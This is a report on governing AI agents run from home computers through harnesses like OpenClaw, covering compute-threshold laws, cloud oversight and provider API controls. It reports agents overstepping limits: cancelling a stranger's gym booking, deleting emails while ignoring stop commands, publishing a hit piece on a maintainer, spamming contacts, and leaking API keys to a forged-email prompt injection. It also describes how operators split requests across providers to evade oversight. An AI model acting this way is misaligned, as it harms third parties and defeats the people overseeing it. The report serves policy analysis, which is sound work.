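# Governing AI agents that run on consumer hardware

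## How an agent runs on a home computer, and who can see or stop it

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It can open a web page, fill in a form, read the response and continue, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Since late 2025, anyone with a home computer has been able to run an agent using free software and a paid connection to a company's AI model.

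The harness is the software on the home computer. It sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results. The model runs in a data centre. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, and is often also the model's developer. The harness communicates with the model over the internet through a model API, and each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to the provider. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the harness and sets the agent's task.

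Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), known as a compute threshold. These laws place duties on the company that trained the model. They do not cover an operator at home, who runs the model but did not train it.

The best-known harness is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released as open-source software in November 2025. Less than three months later, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users give stars to bookmark projects they like, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) lists 372,800 stars as of 19 May 2026. Stars measure interest better than use. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Agents Unleashed* that people installed OpenClaw millions of times within days after it suddenly became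 famous in January, and that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines to run agents around the clock. These figures don't show how many agents are still running.

### One task, step by step

A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes what happens when the operator sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking how much this month's phone bill is.

1. OpenClaw runs as a background process on the home computer. It receives the message, converts it to a standard format and places it in a queue for the right conversation.
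2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will get: standing instructions, a list of available skills, notes about the operator and the conversation so far. The model has no other access to past conversations.
3. The harness sends this package to the provider, whose computers run the model on it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, as opposed to training.
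4. The model outputs either a reply to the operator or a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its settings. Here the tool call is to open the phone company's website in a browser.
5. The harness carries out the tool call. The browser runs on the home computer, so the phone company's website receives a visit from the operator's own internet connection.
6. The harness converts the page into a list of its buttons, fields and text, adds the list to the context and sends a new request. The model outputs the next tool call, which is to log in with the operator's stored password.
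7. The cycle repeats through the billing pages until the model outputs ordinary text. The harness sends that text to the operator over WhatsApp: the amount, the due date and a comparison with last month.

The model only outputs text, and the harness uses that text to operate the phone company's website. The provider therefore cannot directly stop a click in the browser. But it receives a running transcript, because each new request repeats the earlier steps along with the latest result, at least until the harness condenses old material to save room. That transcript can contain a lot of private information. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, warns in its *Case Study* (2026) that OpenClaw may send an operator's files and emails to the provider as context without the operator realising it.

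The operator does not have to start each task. In the tutorial's settings, the harness contacts the model every 30 minutes between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. to check for new messages and scheduled jobs, which makes about 32 requests a day even if the operator types nothing.

### What the home computer does

The home computer passes messages along, runs the browser and keeps the agent's notes in text files and a small database. Nearly all the heavy computation is inference, which happens in the data centre.

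ZeroClaw, a rival harness that can import an OpenClaw agent's memory, is the clearest example of how little the home machine needs. Its developers advertise that it runs on ten-dollar hardware in under 5 megabytes of RAM, against more than a gigabyte for OpenClaw. But the sample measurements they publish come from a Mac running the program's help and status commands. An agent does far more than that on a working day, and a browser would need much more RAM. Even a hundredfold increase, though, would fit on a Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's computer with one gigabyte.

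The operator pays for inference as the agent uses it. freeCodeCamp estimates that moderate use of Claude Sonnet, a mid-priced model from Anthropic, costs one to two dollars a day, and that heavy use, with hundreds of messages, costs three to five. A bill of that size would not stand out among those of a provider's other customers.

An operator can also change models easily, because the model's name is a line in a settings file. With a second API key, the operator can edit that file to move the agent to another provider. ZeroClaw comes with connections to 28 providers and accepts the address of any other compatible service. Its sample settings send requests for a Claude model through OpenRouter, an intermediary (a business that resells or passes on access to another company's model).

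### Who sees the task and who can stop it

Several parties besides the operator and the provider can handle part of a task. A cloud host is involved only if the operator rents a server for the harness, and a payment service only if the task includes a payment.

| Party | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The account behind the API key and the text of every request sent to it, including tool results. It sees nothing that goes to other providers. | It can refuse requests or close the account. The agent then stalls until the operator connects another model. |
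| Intermediary | The same text in transit, and the customer who pays for it. The provider may see only the intermediary's account. | It can cut the customer off from every model it resells. |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, the server's activity and the addresses it contacts. | It can shut the server down, which halts the harness whatever model it uses. |
| Operator | The agent's messages, notes and logs, if the operator reads them. | The operator can end the program, cancel the API key or change the instructions. |
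| Home machine | Every command, file and connection, if monitoring software records them. | It can block a program, a file or a website, or hold an action for approval. The operator controls these settings. |
| Network | Addresses, times and volumes of traffic. Encryption hides the content unless traffic passes through an inspecting proxy. | It can block the address of a model API or a website. |
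| Target website | The actions that reach it and the account that takes them. It does not see the operator's instructions. | It can refuse an action, demand proof of a human, suspend the account and correct its own records. |
| Payment service | The payer, the payee and the amount, both for model access and for anything the agent buys. | It can decline a payment and sometimes reverse one. |

The provider receives the most text but may not know who holds the account. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require it to verify the account holder's identity and sometimes what they want the service for. The target website sees the harmful action but not the conversation behind it. An agent identifier, a credential that an agent shows to a website, could link the action to an operator.

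Endpoint monitoring, which tracks what software does on the operator's own computer or network, could provide the fullest record of an agent's activity, but OpenClaw's default settings make this monitoring harder. IMDA found that the agent inherits all the privileges of the user account that installs it and writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

Even an agent's operator can be too far away to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI researcher at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete, and it began deleting them. By her account, reported in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, the agent ignored the commands she sent from her phone, and she had to run to her Mac Mini to stop it. Websites can do better with simple tools such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles they use to exclude automated visitors.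 Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes an OpenClaw agent with its own credit card that made no sales and kept running into CAPTCHAs.

### The gym waitlist

In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who works in the AI business in Melbourne, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the events on 10 August.

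The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reproduces the messages in the most detail. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for another class, asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place, that it "actually went through", and that Bird was now third.

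Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The gym's software checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding someone to a waitlist, and it refused the agent's attempts to do either for another person. It did not check identity before a cancellation. The stranger could only rejoin at the back of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them. Bird then had the agent draft an email to the software company about the flaw, which he approved before it was sent.

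In his own, milder account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that the agent "could cancel other members' reservations" but did not say it had done so, and he left out his question about the waitlist. He later deleted the post without giving a reason and declined an interview, according to the BBC report that SigmaLive reprinted as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

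The press accounts also disagree about the order of events. According to The Next Web, ABC reported that the first cancellation came before Bird asked for anything. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the cancellation after his request to move up. The order affects how much of the harm Bird invited. The agent's quoted message fits either version.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* combines Bird's post and the ABC story in one record. A note from the Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treats the case as an example of specification gaming, where an agent meets its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. Neither source adds independent evidence. The software company would not discuss the matter, so the public evidence comes from Bird's account and the messages that ABC quoted.

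An experiment by the security firm Aikido makes the story more believable. Aikido built an imitation gym website with the same two flaws and ran ten conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 through an April version of OpenClaw. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent got around the booking limit in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message, and cancelled another user's reservation in two. Nobody had told it to exploit a flaw. Aikido had left the model's extended reasoning off and expected more refusals with it on, so the rates are specific to this set-up. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary booking request can be enough to start such behaviour.

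### The MJ Rathbun agent

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, as Willison recounts, and Shambaugh rejected it. Matplotlib requires each change to have a human contributor who can show that they understand it. The maintainers introduced that policy after a surge of poor code from agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece*.

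The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. It gathered information about Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy. It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

Shambaugh used public GitHub data to reconstruct the timing in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that no human was at the keyboard, but an operator could still have ordered the attack and then left the agent to carry it out.

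Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog, the operator described a social experiment in which an agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw all of the agent's work. The operator supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment from a maintainer, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

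The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running for the rest of those six days and never explained why. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right. The file contained no jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. It also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

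Nobody has verified this statement. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human only posed as an agent. Better evidence is unlikely to turn up. The operator deleted both the virtual machine and the rented server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Because the server was rented, a hosting company could have switched the agent off if anyone had known which company to ask.

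### Four kinds of operator

A control that works on Bird may do nothing about Rathbun's operator, and other operators are harder still to reach.

The careless hobbyist runs an agent under their own name and pays for the model with their own account. Harm comes from giving the agent too much access or not watching it closely enough. Bird is one example. Another is Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who gave OpenClaw access to his text messages. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A provider can find such a person in its customer records, and a warning or a safer default setting would probably be enough.

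The anonymous experimenter may intend no more harm than the hobbyist, but keeps the agent's accounts separate from their own identity and may split its requests among several providers. This type is based on Rathbun's operator. The victim has nobody to complain to, and the agent can keep running until the operator loses interest.

A criminal using someone else's account sends requests with a stolen API key, so the provider's records point to the victim. Home agents are a good place to steal keys, because OpenClaw stores them in files that the agent can read. freeCodeCamp reports that Luca Beurer-Kellner, a researcher at the security firm Snyk, sent an OpenClaw agent a forged email asking for its configuration file, and the agent replied with the whole file, including the keys. Criminals can also steal keys through malicious add-on skills. IMDA cites scans of ClawHub, a public marketplace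 for skills, that found 341 malicious ones on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some skills posing as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers installed software that steals data from Apple computers.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, run it at home. The agent's harness stays the same, but it sends no requests to a model API, so no provider can refuse them. freeCodeCamp shows operators how to send tasks involving medical records or account numbers to a small Llama model on their own machine. Privacy is a good reason to do this, but the same settings would also work for someone whom every provider had banned. The home machine has to perform the inference itself, which a ten-dollar board cannot do for a capable model. Outsiders can still act, but only through the network, the websites the agent visits and the payments it makes.

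## What training-compute thresholds cover

Legislators adopted compute thresholds to pick out the few companies whose models could cause large-scale harm. The thresholds place no duty on operators, whether hobbyists or criminals, and affect home agents only through the rules those companies set for their customers.

### Why regulators chose compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators prefer compute to data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs are detectable, because they need buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable, meaning governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, since a developer can count the operations in a training run.

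Heim and Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a developer can estimate the count before training starts, from the planned model size and amount of data. A regulator can then require precautions, such as protection against theft, before the model exists. Costs also rise with compute. They estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, which leaves most academic researchers and small firms out of scope. Those figures assume a low rental price and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

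Training compute is only loosely connected to danger. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and formulas called scaling laws describe this relationship. Lower loss tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails. Each of these relationships is inexact, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

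Regulators can't detect or restrict a home agent the way they can a large training run. The agent can run on a ten-dollar board that draws too little power to notice, and no export control could keep that board from an operator. The agent's inference runs on a provider's servers, mixed in with other customers' work.

### The thresholds now

The laws differ in their numbers and penalties, but all of them place the main duties on the developer.

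| Law | Status | Training threshold | Who bears the duty | Inference and the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | The developer, which the Act calls the "provider" | The count leaves out customers' inference. Crossing the threshold creates no duty for an operator. |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 | The developer, with more duties for large companies | The count covers training and later modification. The duties do not fall on operators. |
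| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 10^26 | Large developers | The count covers training. The duties do not fall on operators. |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | The developer, with separate reporting by cloud hosts | The order did not count inference or place the threshold duties on operators. |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced July 2026 | 10^26 | The developer, in tiers by size | The definition counts training and later modification. Someone who only runs a model is not a "frontier developer". |

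In Europe, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities and therefore posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The count includes fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the computing used to generate artificial training data. It therefore includes some inference, but only inference the developer runs before release.

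The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Other parts of the Act place duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems. But the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, which would include using an agent to book a gym class.

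The EU threshold may change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a procedure for rebutting the presumption of risk. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

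President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Trump administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*), but the two state laws use the same threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would write the same number into federal law. The 22 July draft prints "10✖26", or 260 operations, which must be a typo for 10^26. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer.

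The bill classifies developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and the bill also provides for its assessment by a licensed verification organisation. An operator fits the bill's description of a third party to whom a developer makes a model available.

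The bill addresses risks far larger than most harm from a home agent. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition includes a model that evades its user's control, but a cancelled gym reservation or a hostile blog post falls far short of that level of harm.

LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

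### Counting an agent's inference

A legislature could try to reach operators by counting the computing they buy. The arithmetic shows what such a law would catch.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so the usual rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

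For example, an agent might run on a model with 100 billion active parameters and use 10 million tokens a day. This is heavy use, equivalent to 200 requests of 50,000 tokens each, but an agent can reach it because each request repeats the earlier steps.

- Per day: 2 × 100 billion × 10 million = 2 × 10^18 FLOP
- Per year: 2 × 10^18 × 365 = 7.3 × 10^20 FLOP
- Agents needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year: 10^25 ÷ (7.3 × 10^20) ≈ 13,700

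Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, one A100 could do the agent's whole year of inference in less than four weeks.

The rule of thumb leaves out the extra computation that a long context requires, and it overstates the total if the provider reuses stored results for repeated text. But the margin is wide enough that, even with a model ten times larger, it would take about 1,370 agents to reach 10^25.

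| Customer | Tokens a day | FLOP a year | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one lightly used agent | 1 million | 7.3 × 10^19 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Hobbyist with one heavily used agent | 10 million | 7.3 × 10^20 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Office of 1,000 people, each using 10,000 tokens | 10 million | 7.3 × 10^20 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Company with 13,700 heavily used agents | 137 billion | 10^25 | All of it |

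A per-customer threshold of 10^25 FLOP a year would cover large firms but not hobbyists. It would also give the provider little new information, because the provider can already identify its large customers from their bills. At freeCodeCamp's estimate of three to five dollars a day for heavy use, the company in the last row would pay $15 million to $25 million a year.

A threshold low enough to cover one heavily used agent would also cover the office of 1,000 people, because both buy the same amount of computing. Harm doesn't require much computing either. A long conversation of one million tokens takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of 10^25. Operators could also stay below the threshold by splitting their requests among providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for other reasons. If a criminal used a stolen key, the usage would count against the key's owner.

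Operators can see how many tokens they bought, but they often can't calculate the compute used because companies keep the number of active parameters secret. The provider would have to calculate it, and a regulator would have to trust or check the result.

### Duties passed down to the operator

The threshold laws often cover the model behind a commercial API. Developers rarely publish their training compute, but a leading model such as the one Bird used is very likely above 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has to manage the model's risks, for example by setting conditions for customers.

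Companies can already restrict customers' use of their models. According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy allows it to slow, suspend and finally end a customer's access. Customers who use an Anthropic model through Google's cloud service must also accept Google's rules. For certain advanced models, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, those rules include keeping prompts and responses for 60 days. An operator who doesn't know about compute thresholds can therefore still face restrictions because of a model's capabilities.

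But a contract is weaker than a law. The company writes the terms, decides how strictly to enforce them and can change them for commercial reasons. The usual penalty is loss of access, which doesn't help the person who lost a place on the waitlist. A developer whose legal duty concerns catastrophic or systemic risk also has little statutory reason to police small harms, although it may want to protect its reputation.

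The terms also apply only to the company's own service. An operator can switch to another provider, or to a smaller model whose developer has no duties under the compute threshold. The smaller model may be less capable, but many household tasks don't need the best one available.

### What cloud hosts can see

Cloud hosts rent out the chips on which many developers train their models. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require these hosts to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. As Ansari explains, a host would verify who was buying large amounts of computing power, who owned and ran the customer's business, and what the computing power was for. It would also add up the customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. It would not need to read the customer's data or code.

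Heim and colleagues later proposed a broader role for cloud hosts as regulatory intermediaries. A host would secure the systems on its premises, keep records, verify developers' claims and enforce rules by cutting off access. Hosts already collect much of the necessary information for billing, including the type and number of chips, hours of use, network traffic and power draw. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

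The US government began to adopt parts of this approach. Executive Order 14110 included a reporting rule for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud hosts report certain large training runs by foreign customers. According to Lu, the reports would have included the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

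The host could not learn from these checks who was using a home agent. When a provider rents ten thousand chips to serve a model, the host's customer is the provider. The host has records of the total chip-hours but not the list of API accounts, which the provider keeps. Even if the host applied every check perfectly, it would learn only that a well-known AI company was running a large model.

The harness is just as hard to identify. If it runs on a home computer, it never uses a cloud host's chips. Rathbun's operator did rent a server, but a harness needs only a small, ordinary machine. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required know-your-customer (KYC) checks only for customers with enough computing power to train a covered model, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes. A server running one agent would have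 been far below that level.

Amazon and Google are partial exceptions because they sell access to models as well as renting out chips, so they have accounts for API customers. A rule written for chip rental would not cover those accounts unless it also applied to model access.

Requiring hosts to look further inside their customers' systems would raise legal problems. Cloud customers can hold their own encryption keys or use confidential computing, which hides data from the host even during processing. Lu argues that American law probably permits the government to require objective usage figures, such as processing power and training time. But compelling access to encrypted content could be an unconstitutional search, and forcing a host to build decryption tools could violate its freedom of speech. Usage figures, which hosts can report most safely, are the least useful information for finding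 an individual operator.

### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold as an "initial filter". They say it should identify models that deserve attention, and tests of those models should then determine the safeguards. They point out that EU law already uses simple thresholds elsewhere, such as requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. They also say that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. Discrimination rules should depend on how a system is used, and criminal and liability law should apply whatever the system's size.

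In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute thresholds select the right models. She notes that governments did not justify their choices of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at a given scale. Smaller models also keep overtaking larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. Better data and training methods can also raise performance without more compute.

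Her examples are better evidence against a permanent threshold than against using compute at all. The larger models are mostly older, so the comparisons partly reflect progress in training methods. The examples also compare models by number of parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in training operations. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Heim and Koessler argue that, with the same methods, a developer who cuts training compute will usually get a weaker model.

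A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, though. Ansari reports that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. This decline is an argument for lowering thresholds.

As training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. Regulators who can't examine that many models have a reason to raise the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise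 its threshold, so lowering it to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute would require a new law.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company where she then led a research group, also favours dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops models, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the need for clear counting rules is hard to dispute.

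An error in a compute threshold matters more when the rules for models above it are stricter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if companies only have to register those models with the government, a mistake means some extra paperwork. Banning a model's release would require much better evidence. The paper adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

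Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a model can gain capability after training when someone uses more compute on each request. This problem bears directly on agents. Developers commonly increase model size and training data together, so training compute grows with the square of model size, while inference compute grows only in proportion to size. The usual inference compute per request is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of training compute. They put it at about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

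Suppose someone uses 1,000 times more compute on each request, or 10^14 FLOP, for example by having the model make many attempts and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request usually brings the same benefit as about 100 times more training compute. The model would then perform as if its developer had trained it with 10^26 FLOP, but its actual training compute would still be below every threshold in the table. (Their worked example mistakenly uses 10^15 FLOP, which is 10,000 times more.) In mathematics and coding, where gains continue for longer, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. These are rough estimates from experiments designed for other purposes.

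Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding the equivalent of this extra inference to the model's training total. That could work when the developer builds the additional attempts into its product. With a home agent, the operator can set the harness to try again, check its work or call several models after the developer has calculated the total. The developer would then owe duties because of a setting on someone else's computer. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect enforcement to be difficult because hundreds of models exceed 10^23 FLOP, but they note that the cost of extra inference may limit the problem.

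The filter is justified as a way to decide which developers must test their models and report to a regulator, because it is easy to apply and nobody has offered a better measure that is available before training. For home agents, Hooker's objection matters more, because much of the risk depends on choices made after training. In Bird's case, the harm also depended on a flaw in the gym's booking system, which no count of training compute would reveal.

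### When inference controls can replace hardware controls

If training thresholds don't cover the operator, regulators could instead control inference, the stage when people run the model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares 20 inference controls with 20 hardware controls and examines when one kind can replace the other.

Nine of the inference controls have a close counterpart in hardware. Identifying an API customer resembles know-your-customer checks on someone renting chips, and suspending an account resembles a remote off-switch built into a chip. Under Ansari's "conditional substitution principle", the two controls in such a pair give comparable coverage if the activity the regulator cares about takes place mainly at the stage where the control applies, and if there is a limit to how far people can replace training compute with inference compute.

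Home agents fail the first condition if the control applies only to training, because the operator acts after training ends. The extra-inference technique that Pistillo and Villalobos describe makes it doubtful that they meet the second. A regulator therefore can't assume that strict control of training runs makes control of inference unnecessary.

Ansari concludes that three hardware-based inference controls become more important when the conditions fail. One restricts the countries where a model may run, which requires chips whose location can be verified. This would help a government find a data centre operating where it should not, but it would do little about a legitimate data centre serving Bird, because the chip's location is the same whether the customer is careful or careless.

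The principle rests on one researcher's classification of the controls, and no one has tested whether it measures how much misuse each control would prevent. It also does not cover seven controls that have no hardware counterpart, including sandboxes, which are isolated environments that contain the effects of an agent's tools, and limits on the actions an agent may take. For a home agent, these controls act closest to the point of harm, because they apply when the model's output is about to become an action.

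## Restricting and withdrawing access at the model API

A home agent needs a new response from the model at every step, so a provider can interrupt it without access to the operator's computer. The provider can slow the account down, block particular outputs, reserve its strongest models for approved customers, suspend an account or key, or withdraw a model from everyone. Providers already do all of this, mostly to manage capacity and enforce their own terms. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours.

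### From slowing an agent to cutting it off

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can use per minute. Ansari collected providers' published limits. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its fourth tier allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. OpenAI raises a customer's limits as total payments pass $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000, so new accounts start with low limits. When an agent exceeds its limit, the provider returns an error, and the harness can wait and try again.

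An agent can do plenty of harm within these limits. Fifty requests a minute is 72,000 a day, while the heavily used agent in the earlier calculation makes 200 a day. If each of the 500 messages that Chris Boyd's agent sent took one request, the agent could have sent them all in ten minutes under the lowest tier's limit. A limit of five requests a minute would have stretched that to 100 minutes, perhaps long enough for him to notice. Slowing the gym agent would have achieved nothing, because a cancellation takes only a few requests.

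A spending limit stops the agent when the budget runs out. A heavily used agent that costs three to five dollars a day would reach a $20 limit within a week. Customers can set these limits themselves, so the limits mainly protect whoever is paying, including someone whose API key has been stolen.

Output blocking is more selective. If the provider blocks a tool call, such as a click in the browser, the harness never receives the instruction and can't carry it out. Providers usually do this with a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses for dangerous content.

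Ansari found that the four large providers in the study block outputs in different ways. Anthropic filters on its own servers and reports the refusal to the harness. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for four categories of harm but keeps some other filters fixed. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's software can call. When an agent runs on a home computer, its operator decides whether the harness calls that service and how strictly to set the adjustable filters. A rule meant to restrain operators would therefore have to require filters that the provider runs and the customer can't turn off.

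An agent can keep running after one of its requests is blocked. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Some of Fable's safeguards were invisible at first, so operators could not tell when one had affected an answer. Anthropic apologised and made them visible within days of the launch, as Willison recorded, and said its API would return a reason for each refusal.

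Suspending an account stops every agent that uses it. Cancelling a single key is less disruptive, because the owner of a stolen key can create another and carry on. In both cases the harness keeps running on the home computer, but its requests to the model fail. The agent may stop halfway through a task, for example after cancelling one booking and before making the next, and the provider can't reverse anything the agent has already done.

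Withdrawing a model affects every customer who uses it, whatever they use it for. Companies routinely retire old models, and OpenAI emails customers in advance and gives them time to move. A home operator then only has to pick another model.

### Which controls exist, and against whom they work

Fifteen of Ansari's 20 inference controls, including all those described above, are in production, meaning that at least one major provider sells or runs the underlying technology. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need further research, and one is speculative. A regulator could therefore require rate limits or suspension procedures without waiting for new technology. But a control can be in production even if outsiders can't check whether it works or a determined attacker could defeat it.

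Ansari rates resistance separately, against 12 types of adversary. Each type combines one of three levels of capability, the highest being a state, with one of four roles: the model's developer, the company deploying it, a user, or someone who retrains it. The table gives the ratings for the controls in this section. The control in each row doesn't apply to the remaining types.

| Control | Effect on a home agent | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
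|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | It slows down or pauses. | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Output blocking | It loses one step, or a weaker model answers. | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Access by customer | It can't use the stronger model. | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Suspension or withdrawal | It stalls until the operator connects another account or model. | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The controls work best against users with few resources, a category that would include Andrew Bird and most other hobbyists. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 controls as adequate against such users, six against moderately capable users, and three against state-level ones. None is adequate against a state that deploys a model on its own servers, because almost all of them depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. They have the same weakness when a hobbyist downloads a model, a case the ratings leave out.

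The figures for output blocking may make it look better than it is. Where providers' designs differ, Ansari generally rates the most defensive one because a regulator could require it. Without such a requirement, an operator can choose the provider with the weakest filter. The ratings are also judgements based on companies' documentation. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven controls and agreed on five, but nobody has measured how much misuse each control prevents.

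### One model, two levels of access

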